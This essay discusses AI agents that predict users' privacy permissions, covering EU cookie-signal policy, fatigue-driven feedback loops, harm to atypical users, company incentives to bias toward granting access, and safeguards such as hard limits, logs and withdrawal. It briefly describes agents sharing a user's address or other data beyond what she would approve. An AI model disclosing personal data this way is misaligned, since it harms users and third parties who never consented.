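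Governments in the Council of the EU dropped the article in June 2026. The position they agreed on October 21 contains no such duty for browsers, and the European Parliament probably won't settle its own position until February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). A coalition of 19 groups wants the article back, with signals that bind each company separately for each purpose (Rijo, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out*, 2026). That would bring the signals closer to the "specific" consent the GDPR requires. But even in this version, software would pass on a choice the user had made, which is much easier to defend than predicting one.

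### Tired answers, unusual people and old preferences

A predictor that perfectly copied the approvals the traveller skimmed would repeat all 12 wrong grants and still score 100% when tested against her recorded answers.

Morel and colleagues warn that learning from behaviour can create a feedback loop that reinforces the same decisions. As the model allows more by itself, the user sees fewer prompts and has fewer chances to refuse. The user's approvals also aren't independent evidence, because ten in a row may reflect one decision repeated. PYMNTS's summary of *Contextual Consent* (2026), a study of a large online platform, reports that each consent choice can affect the next.

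Developers can reduce the problem by learning only from settings that users chose deliberately, or by giving less weight to quick answers late in a session. They can also keep asking users about a few requests that the model could decide, as Chrome does. None of these methods reliably identifies answers given out of fatigue, because someone who knows the request well may also approve it quickly. Asking a few questions when the user isn't in the middle of a task would probably give better evidence, though the questions would be about hypothetical cases.

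Learning from similar users creates a different risk, that the majority's choices override those of people who differ. In Wu and colleagues' test, the accuracy of recommendations based on other people ranged from 89.5% for the users served worst to 99.5% for those served best. A woman who is hiding her address from a violent former partner may answer like most people about shopping and travel. If an app then asks to share her location with her contacts, nothing in those answers would lead the model to predict that she will refuse.

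A fixed default also suits the majority and never learns from her refusals, but she can see it and change it before anything happens. A predictor may need to mispredict her choice once before it learns her preference, and that one mistake could put her in danger.

Preferences also change. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) describes someone who used to share personal moments freely on Instagram and Facebook and now wants to hide part of that history, which would mean reviewing thousands of posts. A predictor trained on the earlier years would keep sharing. Standing rules go out of date too, but users can read them. Giving more weight to recent answers helps with gradual change, but not after a divorce or a new diagnosis, when the user may want different permissions immediately. Users therefore need a simple way to tell the assistant to stop relying on old answers.

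### Companies and people who were never asked

A company can bias a predictor towards granting access without deceiving anyone. It could grant requests at 60% confidence that the user would approve, but require 95% confidence to refuse them. It could also train the predictor for overall accuracy, which rewards predicting approval when most people approve most requests. An agent with more access can finish more tasks, so the company will notice wrong refusals as failed tasks, but most wrong grants won't appear in its figures.

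Consent banners show how strong such incentives can be. The think tank Bruegel attributes their misleading designs to the profit companies make when more people accept. Google's Chrome browser quiets notification requests from other companies' websites, but Google lobbied against Article 88b, which would have made it easier to refuse tracking everywhere at once. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, describes intensive lobbying before the Council moved to delete the article.

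Competition might discipline a company whose assistant shares too much, but only if users notice. Solove's remedy is to make consent count for less. It would give a company only a weak licence to use data, subject to four duties:

- to obtain consent appropriately;
- not to thwart people's reasonable expectations;
- to be loyal to them;
- to avoid unreasonable risk.

This suits predicted permissions well, because the company would owe these duties no matter how doubtful the consent was. A predictor that favoured its maker's access over the user's interests would be hard to reconcile with the duty of loyalty.

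Some disclosures concern people who had no say in them. Uploading a contact list exposes everyone in it, and an AI note-taker records everyone in a meeting. Bougiakiotis (2026), in *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*, rejects the assumption that sharing data mainly concerns the person who shares it. If he is right, an agent can't solve the problem by predicting the user's answer or by asking for it, because the decision doesn't belong to the user alone.

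A system could instead check whether sharing fits the norms for that information, but it first has to recognise who the information is about. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on scenarios involving several people's data. Six recognised more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to more than one person. But seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people affected, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate. Sharing was inappropriate in every scenario, so a model that always objected would have scored 100% on that judgement. The models were from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and current ones may do better.

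### Which safeguards would help

Asking the user about uncertain requests returns some decisions to them, but it also brings back many of the prompts. It doesn't help when the model is confident but wrong, as it might be about the woman hiding her address. Freiberger's assistant would use a better test than confidence alone, because it would ask the user about high-risk cases as well as uncertain ones. It would explain what it was unsure about and why that mattered to this user.

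Limits that no prediction can override would protect the user more reliably, because she sets them herself before the request arrives. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of developers, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, 56.1% ruled out full administrative access, and 23.4% ruled out deletion. But a ban on all personal information would stop an agent from booking a flight.

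Narrower limits, such as never sharing a home address with anyone outside a chosen list, are more practical. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests setting fixed limits on certain actions and leaving the agent flexible elsewhere. For highly sensitive decisions, it suggests requiring users to authenticate instead of answering yes or no. Salerno and colleagues add that users should be able to rule out whole approaches, such as anything that requires their password, as well as single actions.

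Making permissions expire mainly helps when the user's preferences change. But if 20 permissions expire on the same fixed date, the user gets 20 prompts and may approve them all. It makes more sense for access to end with the task, for example when the airline has issued the ticket. The answers the model learned from can expire too, but its predictions usually get worse with less history.

A readable log lets users know what the assistant decided. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' agreements, would show which policies an agent accepted, which clauses it checked before each action and how it reasoned. Few research systems explain their decisions; only one of the 39 papers Morel and colleagues reviewed explicitly addressed this.

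Users may not read the explanations. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of developers wanted lasting records, but 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning. A short list of unusual or irreversible decisions would probably be more useful than a complete record. The log is also sensitive. Freiberger wants the assistant to keep general patterns on the user's device rather than a detailed history, but he also wants users to be able to audit past choices, which requires some of that detail.

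The safeguard most often missing is a way for users to withdraw an earlier decision. Only two of the assistants that Morel and colleagues reviewed clearly offer this. When a user withdraws a decision, the system should also remove it from the examples the model learns from, or the model may make the same prediction again. The system must also notify any other agents involved, because they may keep acting on the old permission.

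Some disclosures can't be reversed. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that sends the user's address to a restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another. The first restaurant already has the address, so only limiting what the agent could share or having it ask the user first could have kept the address private.
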